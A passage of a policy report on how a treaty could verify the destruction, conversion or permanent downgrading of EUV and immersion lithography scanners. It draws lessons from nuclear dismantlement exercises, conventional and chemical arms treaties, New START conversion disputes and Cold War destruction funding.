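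With so few machines, there is no reason to economize by attending only some of the destructions. If inspectors attend a randomly chosen fraction f, and the owner fakes k of them, the chance that every fake goes unseen is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If an owner fakes three destructions and inspectors attend half of all destructions, the chance that they miss all three fakes is one in eight. Those odds were tolerable under the CFE treaty because three tanks hardly matter among tens of thousands, but three EUV scanners could supply a secret production line.

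Finding enough qualified inspectors would be harder than paying for them. An officer could learn to measure a missile in a short course, but recognizing a substituted stage or reading a scanner's service history takes experience that few people have outside ASML, its suppliers and its customers. Those companies all have an interest in the outcome. The treaty body would need to hire some of their people away and train others well before the first machine was due for destruction.

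Inspections would also continue after the last scanner was destroyed. The INF Treaty gave each side up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, and after May 1991 inspectors used them to confirm that former missile sites had stayed closed. Inspectors had to reach the chosen site within nine hours of naming it. The same right to inspect former EUV fabs would cost little and would make it riskier for an owner to bring hidden modules back into a cleanroom that already has the power, cooling and floor they need.

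## Experiments in witnessing destruction without revealing secrets

INF inspectors could work with measuring tapes partly because crews had removed the warheads before the missiles arrived. Verifying the destruction of a warhead is harder, because an inspector who sees enough to know that it is real may also learn how to build one. ASML and ZEISS would object for a similar reason to foreign engineers watching a crew open a scanner's projection optics or wafer stages. Several governments have practiced this kind of inspection with real or mock warheads. The oldest of these tests measured how often inspectors mistook fakes for real warheads and how many secrets they saw.

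### The American field test of 1967

In the 1960s the United States offered to take 60,000 kilograms of uranium out of weapons use if the Soviet Union gave up 40,000, with each side dismantling warheads to supply it. To find out what Soviet inspectors would learn by checking the dismantling, the U.S. government held a rehearsal called FT-34 at four working weapons plants, with American military officers as the inspectors. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal memo of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, reports that the commission's staff had expected the test to be of doubtful value. *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a formerly secret report by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives the results.

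Twenty-six inspectors, in teams of two or four, examined 72 weapons in four identical batches. Each batch contained ten real weapons due for retirement and eight fakes. The teams had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. They saw the weapons beforehand and the remains afterwards, but not the disassembly.

The four kinds of fake all contained some uranium or plutonium. A practice bomb had a ball of plutonium in its nose, so a Geiger counter would detect radiation in the wrong place. An artillery shell held a uranium bar that a more precise radiation detector should have exposed. A training bomb had steel in place of one of its two nuclear stages, which only an X-ray would show. The designers expected the fourth, a modified warhead from a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass every test.

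The table shows the results by level of access. Each level includes everything in the one above it. The percentages come from the field teams, except in the last row, where weapons laboratory staff judged written descriptions. The score averages specialists' ratings of how useful the exposed information would be to a foreign country.

| What inspectors could do | Fakes detected | Real weapons recognized | Classified items exposed | Items exposed in a purpose-built facility (estimate) | Value of exposed information (score) |
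|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the outside, weigh and measure | 3% | 85% | 34 | 1 | 9 |
| Look through open access doors, use Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 41 | 3 | 18 |
| Take photographs, use neutron and gamma detectors | 53% | 92% | 60 | 5 | 27 |
| Study X-ray images | 62% | 95% | 112 | 59 | 97 |
| Watch the whole disassembly and take samples (on paper only) | 100% | 100% | Not counted | Not estimated | 445 |

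Teams of inspectors who saw only the outside were right about whether a weapon was real 48 percent of the time. If they had trusted the owner and called every weapon real, they would have been right 56 percent of the time, because ten of every 18 were real.

Revealing the first secrets improved detection a lot, but revealing more improved it much less. Moving from the first level of access to the second raised detection by 37 percentage points and the score by about 10. X-rays raised detection by another 9 points and the score by 70. Full access exposed every fake but raised the score by almost 350, partly because some specialists gave extremely high ratings to a complete weapon design.

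Even the 62 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages four designs, and a government that wanted to cheat would look for one that worked and use it every time. At that level, inspectors also called 5 percent of the real weapons fake. At the same rate, they would make 15 false accusations against an owner who honestly gave up 300 scanners.

At the lowest level, 21 of the 34 secrets exposed came from tours of the plants and only two from inspecting the weapons. Empty shipping containers revealed the size of the plutonium cores. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material, whose composition was classified, in a room that workers had already cleaned. The agency estimated that a purpose-built facility with general-purpose tools, masked weapon surfaces and thorough smelting or crushing of the parts would cut the number of secrets exposed from 34 to one at the lowest level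 and from 60 to five at the third. If the detection rate stayed the same, inspectors could then catch about half the fakes while learning few secrets.

The hosts controlled the equipment in the laboratories where inspectors checked the recovered uranium and plutonium, and they secretly manipulated 187 sample tests. The inspectors noticed only seven of these manipulations, mostly because of faulty equipment or staff mistakes, such as a technician mentioning a changed part in front of them. A final team of three professional scientists noticed none of the 12 manipulations it faced. Scanner inspectors should therefore not rely on the owner's instruments to judge whether a mirror is good.

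Weighing everything was no substitute. The teams weighed each batch before and after processing, and the totals differed by as much as 800 pounds. This was only about 3 percent of the batch, but nearly the weight of all the uranium and plutonium in it. A 3 percent error for a 150-tonne machine would be 4.5 tonnes, more than the combined weight of the projection optics and illuminator in a standard EUV scanner.

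### Managed access in the UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on managed access, which means arranging an inspection so that inspectors can confirm a fact without seeing secrets. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The countries swapped roles to keep real weapon secrets out of the exercise. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt.

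The hosts covered sensitive objects, marked off forbidden areas and escorted the inspectors. They took away phones and watches and supplied numbered notepads, which they checked for secrets afterwards. They also supplied all the instruments for the secure area and operated most of them while the inspectors watched. The inspectors had their own office outside that area, where they could use their own computers.

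To check a closed container, the two countries had jointly built an "information barrier". It measured the gamma radiation, compared it with the host's declaration, showed only a green or red light, and then deleted the data. The inspectors used it successfully four times during the bomb's dismantlement.

The inspectors also needed a chain of custody, an unbroken record that the item in each container was the one they had first identified. They glued random patterns of glitter onto the host's seals and photographed them. Later they switched between old and new photographs on a screen so that any change in the pattern would stand out. This worked well, but applying and checking so many seals took a long time. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors never managed to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.

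The secrecy measures had gaps too. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts, and some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. Covers over the dismantling tools protected secrets but could also have hidden a container for smuggling material out.

The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it had been an Odin bomb at the start. The UK-Norway team called this the "initialization problem". Even a perfect chain of custody cannot show that the original object was genuine. The hosts had provided censored documents with serial numbers, dates and signatures, but the team judged that such documents have limited value unless measurements support them.

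A separate exercise in 2010 and 2011 paired two nuclear powers, the United States and the United Kingdom. Their teams played two invented countries that negotiated the equipment and inspection rules before verifying a dismantlement (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* draws the lesson from this exercise that confidence in the process is easy to disrupt.

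### How the chain of custody broke in 2022

France and Germany organized the two NuDiVe exercises at a research center in Jülich, Germany, as part of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part in the first, in September 2019, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. The first exercise concentrated on procedures. The second, in April 2022, added more advanced instruments and is the subject of the University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. The mock warhead contained californium and barium, which imitated the radiation from about 50 grams of plutonium.

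A gamma camera searched the dismantlement room for hidden radioactive material, and a detector at the exit checked people and containers. Another device recorded the warhead's radiation pattern as a template, so that inspectors could later confirm they had the same object without seeing the pattern. Five video cameras, adhesive seals and an electronic seal with a loop of optical fiber were meant to show tampering. The inspectors found that the new technology made their work more efficient and gave them better evidence.

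Even so, the inspection failed on its fourth day. After the simulated dismantling, the hosts should have sealed the container of nuclear material before anyone moved it. Instead, they suggested taking the open container to another room because they wrongly thought they needed a terminal there. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader.

Nobody had searched the second room for radioactive material or sealed its possible exits. One inspector stood by the container among several hosts. Then one of the room's two cameras and the terminal for the electronic seal failed for a few minutes. The hosts brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated. The same day, they connected a computer used for inspection data to a storage device that the inspectors had brought. This broke the agreed procedure and could have compromised the computer.

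The inspectors reported that they could not confirm the dismantlement, because someone might have diverted material while the container was open. The hosts replied that this was impossible. Independent evaluators put much of the blame on poor communication between the team leaders and the people in the controlled area, and on poor preparation, since the pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand. They also thought that no inspector should have had to work alone.

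NTI, an American nonprofit, presents NuDiVe as proof that states with and without nuclear weapons can together create a credible disarmament process. The 2022 exercise is mixed evidence for this. The inspectors resisted pressure to approve a process that the organizers clearly hoped would succeed, which is a good sign that real inspectors would be independent. But a few minutes of confusion undid days of careful work, and nobody could repair the record afterwards.

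Unlike with a warhead, inspectors could identify a scanner's modules again if the chain of custody broke, as long as the modules were still intact. They would need a way to identify a module that does not depend on having watched it continuously.

### Whose secrets a scanner inspection would expose

In these exercises, the host was protecting its own secrets. Most of a scanner's secrets belong to ASML and its suppliers, but the machine belongs to a chipmaker that might like to learn them. If the chipmaker supplied the covers, escorts and instruments, as the Norwegian hosts did, its engineers could study the opened modules while the covers blocked the inspectors' view. ASML or the treaty body would need to control what both the engineers and the inspectors see.

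FT-34 strongly supports destroying scanners in a separate hall instead of the fab where they were used. A tour of a working fab could reveal its layout, its other machines and the products it makes. Even in a separate hall, the frames and tools used to lift modules might reveal the modules' dimensions, like the empty containers in 1967, so the maker should cover them or use general-purpose equipment instead.

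Breaking a mirror destroys the most valuable information in it, its exact shape, but each fragment's coating still has all its layers, and a laboratory could measure their thickness. The NuDiVe inspectors wore protective suits partly to keep them from carrying off radioactive particles. People handling broken optics would need similar clothing and a search on the way out.

Stolen scanner parts are harder to detect than stolen plutonium. In March 2023, the United Nations' disarmament research institute tested radiation measurements on containers at Menzingen in Switzerland (UNIDIR, 2023). The measurements confirmed that an empty container held no nuclear material and flagged one that held depleted uranium. No detector can find a ZEISS mirror in the same way, so guards at the exit would have to open or X-ray every container large enough to hold one. They would also have to search people for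 sensors and encoders, which fit in a pocket.

### Identifying a module without a radiation signature

The initialization problem is easier to solve for scanners than for warheads, because a scanner can be tested without destroying it. Inspectors could bring a marked wafer and have the owner print a simple test pattern on it. If the lines were as fine and well aligned as that scanner model should produce, the machine must contain working optics and stages. The inspectors would measure the wafer in their own laboratory because of what happened in the laboratories of FT-34. The pattern would reveal little, since the resolution of each model is already public.

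This test would expose an owner who had already fitted rejected mirrors, and no one would have to open the machine. By contrast, some of the specialists in the paper part of FT-34 were not quite certain that a weapon would work as designed even after full access to its parts, because a dimensional error too small for them to notice could spoil it.

A successful test print does not identify the scanner or show what happens to its parts afterwards. To check both, inspectors would first compare the modules' serial numbers with ASML's delivery records and service logs. These records are better evidence than the papers on the Odin bomb because the scanner's owner does not write them. But someone could move a label or a data chip from a good module to a bad one.

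Inspectors could therefore add their own marks. A retired scanner never has to print again, so once the crew opened the optics, inspectors could scratch the mirrors or glue glitter to them, which they could not do to a machine in use. They could then identify each mirror from a photograph until the crew broke it. Until the optics were opened, seals on the housing would have to protect the chain of custody. The seals in Norway peeled, so inspectors should first test theirs on the actual surfaces.

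The mirrors might also carry a natural fingerprint. ZEISS measures each one repeatedly during polishing, so it presumably has a map of the tiny errors that remained at the end. These errors are partly accidental, so two mirrors of the same design should have different maps. ZEISS could therefore measure a mirror from a retired scanner and compare it with the map on file to tell whether the mirror was the original. This is an inference from how ZEISS makes mirrors, and no one is known to have tried it on a retired scanner. An immersion lens might be identifiable in a similar way from the errors of the complete lens.

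Comparing a new map of the optic's surface with an earlier one could go wrong in several ways. Years of heat and contamination may have changed the surface, and a repair would certainly have done so. Few organizations besides ZEISS have sufficiently accurate instruments, so a government that distrusted the company would also distrust the result. The maps are also sensitive because they show how precisely ZEISS can polish. An information barrier could help keep them secret. The instrument would compare the two maps internally and show only a green or red light, as the British and Norwegian device did with gamma radiation. Both sides would have to examine the instrument beforehand, and neither could leave the other alone with it.

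Because the measurement would be slow, inspectors might use it only on a random sample or when the chain of custody had broken. Slides on disarmament verification from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, recommend a similar approach for warheads, with records of origin and chain of custody as the main evidence, checks selected at random, and radiation measurements used only as a backup to confirm the presence of nuclear material.

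A small sample can be enough to deter repeated cheating. Suppose an owner swaps one of the six projection mirrors in each of ten scanners, and ZEISS checks one randomly chosen mirror from each. The chance of finding at least one swapped mirror is

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84 percent, if the measurement itself is reliable. An owner who swapped a single mirror in only one scanner would escape five times out of six, but would gain just one mirror of the six that a set needs.

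## Conversion and permanent downgrading in place of destruction

A state required to give up 200 immersion scanners will probably ask to keep them for making car electronics. Arms-control treaties have allowed similar conversions of tanks, chemical plants, bombers and submarines. For scanners, the equivalent is permanent downgrading, a conversion that leaves the machine working but unable to regain its former capability at reasonable cost. In the older treaties, conversion usually included damage that was hard to undo. When the United States left out that damage on some of its submarines, Russia complained, and the two countries never resolved the dispute.

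### How tanks became bulldozers

The CFE treaty let each state convert up to 5.7 percent of its declared tanks, capped at 750, or 150 tanks, whichever was greater. For other armored vehicles, the limit was 15 percent, capped at 3,000, or 150 vehicles, whichever was greater. The treaty's protocol lists nine vehicle types that states could convert and 14 permitted uses, including bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and quarry vehicles. States could not put converted vehicles into service with their armed forces.

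The crew had to remove the turret and disable the gun with the same cuts as for destruction. It could leave the openings for the final drives alone, since a bulldozer has to move. It cut away the top armor from the front of the hull to the middle of the turret opening, along with a strip of the side armor and at least the upper third of the front plate. The converted vehicle could still drive, but it had lost half the rim needed to hold a new turret.

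A tank stopped counting once the crew had made these cuts, before it was rebuilt as a bulldozer. Other states could inspect the cutting and the finished vehicle, but not the rebuilding in between. If the owner abandoned the conversion after the cuts, it had to destroy the vehicle. A scanner treaty could likewise have a crew break the critical module before the owner spends anything on the conversion.

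The CFE quota would work poorly for scanners. 5.7 percent of China's estimated 343 imported immersion scanners is 19 machines, but the quota's minimum of 150 would cover 44 percent of them.

### Chemical plants with a new purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows conversion only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". Article V, in the copy on Lewik, also sets a standard for the result. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful plant that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. The detailed rules, which the OPCW publishes, add several conditions:

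- The owner must justify the request and explain how it will avoid keeping a standby capacity for weapons.
- It must destroy all specialized equipment and remove the building features that set the plant apart from ordinary ones.
- The plant may not handle nerve agents, mustard gas or the chemicals closest to them, and needs permission to make anything else that is highly toxic.
- The conference of all member states must approve the request. If any member objects, consultations can last up to 90 days.
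- For ten years after the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, look at everything and take samples, and the owner must report every year. The Executive Council then decides how monitoring continues.

The best-known case is Rabta in Libya, where the government made mustard gas in the 1980s while claiming the site was a medicine factory. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it asked to turn Rabta into a real medicine factory. The deadline for conversions had passed the year before, so the members added a paragraph to the rules to cover states that joined late. Because Libya had already used medicine production as a cover story, other states needed evidence about the equipment and free access to the site. Downgraded scanners present the same difficulty, because an owner can claim that any scanner is printing car chips.

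The Convention also sets a minimum restoration time for weapons plants that states temporarily converted to destroy chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production in such a plant had to take at least as long as in a plant that was closed and under maintenance.

A scanner treaty could adapt the standard in Article V by requiring that a downgraded immersion scanner be no easier to restore than an ordinary dry scanner would be to convert. Dry scanners work without water, and the treaty would presumably not limit them. Converting one to immersion would require at least a new lens and an immersion hood, and probably better stages, so a downgraded scanner would have to lack the same parts to pass the test.

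### The dispute over American submarines and bombers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 800 missile launchers and nuclear bombers. To get below the limit, the United States converted 41 B-52H bombers. It also sealed four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*. Those 56 tubes and 41 bombers equal 12 percent of the limit.

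The original START treaty had been much stricter about submarines. To take launch tubes off the count, the owner had to remove the submarine's whole missile section, or cut out all the tubes together with the hull around them. Under New START, the owner could convert single tubes and choose the procedure. It could make a tube too small for a missile or remove parts needed for a launch. The Russian nuclear analyst Podvig (2018) reports in *New START controversies* that the Americans took out the gas generators that eject the missile and bolted the covers shut.

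In February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry complained in a statement carried by TASS that it could not confirm the result. Podvig explains that Russia objects because a crew could put the generators back, and he understands that the United States does not dispute this. The United States answered that New START does not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could inspect the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. According to Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the State Department has also said repeatedly that it held exhibitions of the converted tubes and bombers.

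Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because the treaty says the other side must be able to confirm the results. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. After someone pointed him to the list of permitted procedures, he conceded that the complaint was weaker than he had thought, because the list included removing a gas generator.

Bombers were harder still. START required crews to alter the weapons bays and external attachment points, then leave the aircraft on view for up to 20 days for the other side to inspect. New START also required converted bombers to look different from nuclear ones and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, to use separate bases. Podvig doubts that converting a bomber can be truly irreversible, because the difference between a nuclear bomber and a converted one is largely a socket that connects the weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the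 aircraft. Many differences between an advanced scanner and a downgraded one would be just as small.

The treaty had no way to settle such a disagreement. If a conversion was ambiguous, the owner had to demonstrate it but did not have to convince the other side. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that an owner could even devise its own method of eliminating missile silos, and the other party could not reject it. Podvig understands that the negotiators left out detailed procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of those in START. The looser rules later gave Russia grounds for complaint.

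The dispute did not end the treaty. A Russian official said in 2018 that Moscow would discuss an extension only once the United States had returned to full compliance, but the two countries extended New START in 2021 anyway. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, it accused the United States of a "material breach". The researcher Andrey Baklitskiy, whom Bugos quotes, called the suspension a political decision. New START expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia could revive its complaint about the converted tubes whenever relations worsened, and it would have had much less to complain about if the tubes had been filled with concrete.

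A scanner treaty should therefore state whether conversion must be irreversible and, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, let other states approve the method before work begins. The rule about separate bases is also worth copying, because owners would find it harder to swap parts between downgraded and advanced scanners if the two were kept in different fabs.

### Six ways to downgrade a scanner

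Nobody has published restoration times for downgraded scanners. The times in the table are estimates based on how the modules work, and they assume the owner has trained technicians.

| Change | Who could reverse it | Likely restoration time | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the immersion hood and water supply | The owner, with a spare hood | Days to weeks | Look under the lens |
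| Destroy the immersion lens and fit a less capable one | ZEISS and ASML, or an owner with a spare lens | Weeks with a spare; otherwise as long as it takes to get one | Watch the lens being broken, then print a test pattern |
| Cut source power | The owner | Hours for a setting; days to weeks for missing hardware | Meter the electricity and count wafers |
| Lock software | Whoever has the key; perhaps the owner's engineers | Hours with the key; unknown without it | Compare the software with an approved copy |
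| Withdraw parts and service | Any supplier, including grey-market dealers | Weeks after parts arrive | Track deliveries and search for hidden stocks |
| Restrict an EUV scanner to research or inspection | The owner | None, unless the hardware changes too | Count wafers and install cameras |

**Removing the immersion system.** Removing the hood that holds water under the lens would stop the scanner from printing usefully. Without water, the steepest rays cannot leave the glass, and the rest no longer focus properly because the lens was designed to work through water. The owner would lose the mature-chip capacity that the conversion was meant to save, yet could refit the hood within weeks.

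**Fitting a less capable lens.** This option is the closest to the conversion of a tank, because the crew destroys the part that matters and the owner keeps the rest. Lenses for dry scanners have a numerical aperture of at most about 0.93. The smallest half-pitch in a single exposure would rise from 36 nanometers to

0.25 × 193 / 0.93 ≈ 52

nanometers. The tightest wiring on a 28-nanometer chip has a half-pitch of about 45, so the scanner could no longer print that layer in one exposure, though it could still make older kinds of chip.

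ASML and ZEISS would have to adapt the machine to the new lens. Destroying the immersion scanner and buying a used dry one might be cheaper. Splitting a layer across more exposures could also recover some of the lost resolution, so the stages matter as well as the lens.

Downgrading the stages alone could preserve more mature-chip capacity. A 28-nanometer chip tolerates larger overlay errors than a 7-nanometer chip, whose finest layers need several exposures that line up closely. If a crew broke the grating plates that the stages use to measure their position and ASML fitted a less accurate system, the scanner might still print 28-nanometer chips but not 7-nanometer ones. However, no such system is on sale, and an owner with other scanners of the same model could take plates from one of them.

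Whichever part changes, the treaty should set limits on what the scanner can do. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute recommend this for export controls, because regulators can measure a scanner's aperture, wavelength and overlay. They report that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28-nanometer chips to make 7-nanometer ones, so the chip generation on a scanner's label is a poor guide to what it can print.

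**Cutting source power.** A weaker light source slows the scanner but doesn't change its resolution, so the scanner can still make equally advanced chips. At 220 wafers an hour, the current standard EUV model finishes a wafer every 16.4 seconds. Suppose exposure takes half of that time and moving the wafer takes the rest. With a tenth of the power, exposure would take ten times as long, and each wafer would need about 90 seconds. The scanner would still process 40 wafers an hour, 18 percent of its former output. The owner could recover some of the lost speed by using a more sensitive film on the wafer, but this would cause more defects.

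Reducing the power of a scanner's light source therefore limits how many chips it can make, but not which kinds. To make the limit harder to reverse, a crew could remove amplifiers from an EUV scanner's drive laser. A similar change to an immersion scanner would not help much, because the owner could connect another laser.

**Software locks.** ASML could change the control software to block the settings a scanner needs to make advanced chips. This would be cheap and would leave the scanner fully usable for other work, but someone with the key could undo it in hours. An owner without the key might copy the software from an unlocked scanner or write its own. Fedasiuk and Torres write that when the US Commerce Department restricted software that unlocks such settings in 2024, Chinese engineers reportedly kept building their own tools for making 7-nanometer chips on older ASML scanners.

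Cutting off the supply of parts would probably stop most EUV scanners within months, once the owner had used up its spares, because they regularly need new collectors and droplet generators. Immersion scanners would last longer. Fedasiuk and Torres want allied governments to stop ASML from servicing advanced immersion scanners in China. They argue that the fleet could otherwise run indefinitely, but they do not estimate how soon it would fail without ASML.

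Such a ban would have to cover parts from every country. In 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said American rules barred the company from using American content to service a limited number of systems in China, but that it could still service them without it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, which reports his remarks, adds that ASML had earned €5.62 billion the previous year from servicing and upgrading machines worldwide. That income would give the company a strong financial reason to oppose a broad ban. Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, said the Dutch government had no control over the parts exports then in dispute and suggested that governments consider controlling parts too (Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*).

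Even a complete ban would leave an owner free to run half its fleet and use the other half for spares.

**Restricting an EUV scanner to research or inspection.** A state might ask to keep an EUV scanner for studying new materials, or for printing test wafers to find defects in masks. If the machine remained intact, the restriction would be only a promise about its use. A laboratory that secretly used the scanner for production 5 percent of the time, at 220 wafers an hour, could complete the EUV work on about 4,800 wafers a year if each chip needed 20 EUV exposures. A wafer has room for roughly 60 chips of the largest size a scanner can print, so this would yield almost 290,000 chips a year, including defective ones. The wafers would still need a fab for the other steps, which inspectors might detect more easily than the printing.

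Older treaties required physical changes even to training equipment. Under START, a bomber converted to a ground trainer had to lose at least a third of each wing or its whole vertical stabilizer, and the owner had to eliminate it when the training ended. A research scanner could similarly be fitted with a permanent plate that blocks nearly all of the light. Laboratories already use small EUV tools that print fields less than a millimeter across, so many experiments do not need a full scanner.

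The treaty would also have to define "research scanner" carefully. Under New START, Russia complained that the United States had excluded four silos from the count by calling them "training silos", a category missing from the treaty. Podvig largely sided with the United States because the silos could not launch a missile. An intact research scanner can print chips, so that argument would not apply to it.

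### What is known about remote disabling

In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable their most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two unnamed people said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. The shut-off applies to EUV scanners. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

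ASML could reportedly trigger the shutdown through the software updates that scanners need during maintenance (TNW, 2024). *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, the longer version of Bloomberg's article published in the Bangkok Post, also links the shutdown to servicing and updates. Both articles rely on the same anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm the claim.

ASML's reported statements since then have been about monitoring and transport. Neither Jacobs, who summarizes the document ASML circulated in Washington in 2026, nor The Economist mentions a shut-off.

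Omroep Brabant's *Actiegroep over ontsporende AI* reports that Joep Meindertsma called ASML's off-switches an international stop button for new AI chips in an interview with the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. ASML gave a noncommittal answer, calling for continued dialogue between governments, industry and research institutes. Bram Nauta, a chip expert at the University of Twente, compared pressing the button to firing a nuclear weapon, because cars, phones and many other devices also need chips. Paul Verhagen, an expert on technology and geopolitics, warned that the United States could retaliate by cutting ASML off from American banks or dollars.

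If ASML can switch scanners off remotely, this would be most useful between a treaty's signature and the destruction of the scanners. ASML could switch condemned machines off at once, and crews could then destroy them over several years. Switching them off would be a poor substitute for destruction, because ASML could presumably switch them on again, perhaps under pressure from its own government. An owner that expected a shutdown could also disconnect its scanners and refuse updates, and it is not publicly known whether they would keep running. No one has reported that immersion scanners, the kind China has, have a comparable switch.

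### Mature chips against permanent loss

Conversion is most useful for immersion scanners. If China kept 100 of its estimated 343 and destroyed the rest, many of the 243 destroyed scanners could come from fabs that make chips for cars, appliances and hospital equipment. Those fabs pose little danger, and a government might refuse any treaty that closed them. Downgrading EUV scanners instead of destroying them would save hardly any capacity for making older kinds of chip, which do not need EUV.

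Even a scanner that can print only coarse patterns can help to make AI chips, however. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern 7-nanometer chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, of which about a dozen need several exposures on an immersion scanner. Suppose there are 80 steps and 12 of them need three exposures each. That makes 36 demanding exposures and 68 ordinary ones, or 104 in total. If a fab had been using its advanced scanners for all 104, moving the ordinary ones to downgraded machines would let the advanced scanners serve

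104 / 36 ≈ 2.9

times as many wafers. The real gain would be much smaller, because fabs already use cheaper scanners for many ordinary layers. But a treaty that limited only the number of advanced scanners could find that conversion increased the output of AI chips. It would also need to count the chips.

The options that preserve the most capacity are also the easiest to reverse. A software lock leaves a scanner as useful as before for permitted work, but undoing it may take only hours. Destroying the lens is slow to reverse, but with the replacement lens the scanner can no longer print the owner's finest mature-chip layers.

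Easy reversal is especially dangerous in a large fleet. Suppose a state has 200 downgraded scanners, a team can restore one in two weeks, and inspectors visit every 13 weeks. If ten teams start just after a visit, they could restore 60 scanners before the next one. Cameras and electricity meters might reveal the work sooner, but they could not stop it, just as monitoring could not stop Iran from reinstalling its stored centrifuges.

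A treaty should therefore stop counting an immersion scanner only after inspectors have watched a crew destroy its lens, whatever the owner does with the rest of the machine. It could still permit software locks, weaker light sources and coarser stages, but scanners with only those changes should continue to count toward the limit. If a government cannot accept losing so many lenses, raising the limit openly and monitoring the extra scanners would be safer than recording them as converted.

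## What destruction cost and who paid

Destroying scanners under a treaty would require money for crews and inspectors, and the owners would lose the value of their machines. That loss could be about a hundred times larger than the cost of the crews and inspectors. The American program that destroyed Soviet weapons after the Cold War paid only for the destruction work, and Ukraine sold some of the weapons to Russia instead of having them destroyed.

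### How the American program paid

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited its nuclear weapons but had little money to dismantle them. That year Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon help through what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program.

*With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014) describes how a government requested help with a particular task and the Pentagon hired an American company, such as Bechtel or Raytheon, which planned the work and paid local firms to do it. Aviation Week's *Raytheon Technical Services Co* lists one of these contracts as "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning the Pentagon reimbursed the company's costs and added a set fee. American managers visited every four to five weeks and had the right to audit the projects.

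In a foreword to Harahan's book, Nunn and Lugar credit the program with destroying more than 2,500 missiles, 1,187 launchers, 33 submarines and 155 bombers. Congress appropriated $3.5 billion for it from fiscal year 1992 to 2000, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. Dividing the money by the number of weapons would not give a reliable cost per weapon, because the program also paid for other work, such as storing nuclear material, and continued after 2000.

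In Ukraine's case, the cost of dismantling weapons can be separated fairly well from the compensation for giving them up, because the United States roughly paid for the first and Russia for the second. By 2002 the United States had spent $471 million on helping Ukraine dismantle its missiles and bombers, while Russia had provided about $5 billion in reactor fuel and gas credits.

Some of the dismantling costs were for infrastructure. Before crews could remove 46 SS-24 missiles from their silos, local firms had to repair 450 kilometers of road and 71 bridges, because each missile in its canister weighed more than 105 tons. Removing scanners should require less of this work, since the fabs already have the access and lifting equipment used to bring the machines in.

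The Americans also had trouble seeing what they were paying for. The director of the missile factory at Pavlograd refused to let them watch workers take the SS-24s apart, citing a secrecy agreement with Russia. As a compromise, a Ukrainian design institute chose points at which workers would stop and cover the secret parts so the contractor's staff could come in and check the work. The same compromise could protect ASML's secrets, but inspectors who come in only at agreed points could miss a swapped mirror.

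### Ukraine's bombers

Ukraine inherited 44 heavy bombers and 1,068 cruise missiles. It spent four years trying to sell the bombers to Russia, while their upkeep cost about $1.3 million a year. In 1998 it turned to the United States, which gave Raytheon a $7 million contract to manage their destruction.

Local crews removed the engines and interior equipment, cut each fuselage in four places and took off the wings. They left the pieces in place for two weeks so that inspectors or satellites could check them, then shredded the aircraft for scrap. One bomber took about 80 days. Ukraine had refused to make the cuts START prescribed because they cost too much, and the treaty's commission accepted cheaper ones.

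After the first two bombers, the Ukrainian air force almost stopped releasing aircraft. The reason became clear in the summer of 1999, when the defense minister announced that Ukraine had offered Russia 11 bombers. The final deal valued each bomber at $25 million and the 581 cruise missiles at $10 million in total, and cut Ukraine's gas debt by $285 million.

NTI's *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning and Transfer Chronology* (2005) reports that the United States spent $13 million on destroying or converting 38 other bombers and 483 missiles, or about $340,000 per bomber. Ukraine earned more than 70 times that amount for each bomber it sold, and it received none of the $340,000 as compensation. UNITED24 Media's *The Story of Ukraine's Heavy Bombers* says that Russia now uses the sold aircraft to bomb Ukraine.

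In the summer of 2000, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russia wanted to buy ten more aircraft. Ukraine denied that any talks had taken place and said it would scrap the aircraft. According to NTI, Ukraine may have been responding to American reminders that aid would stop if it transferred them.

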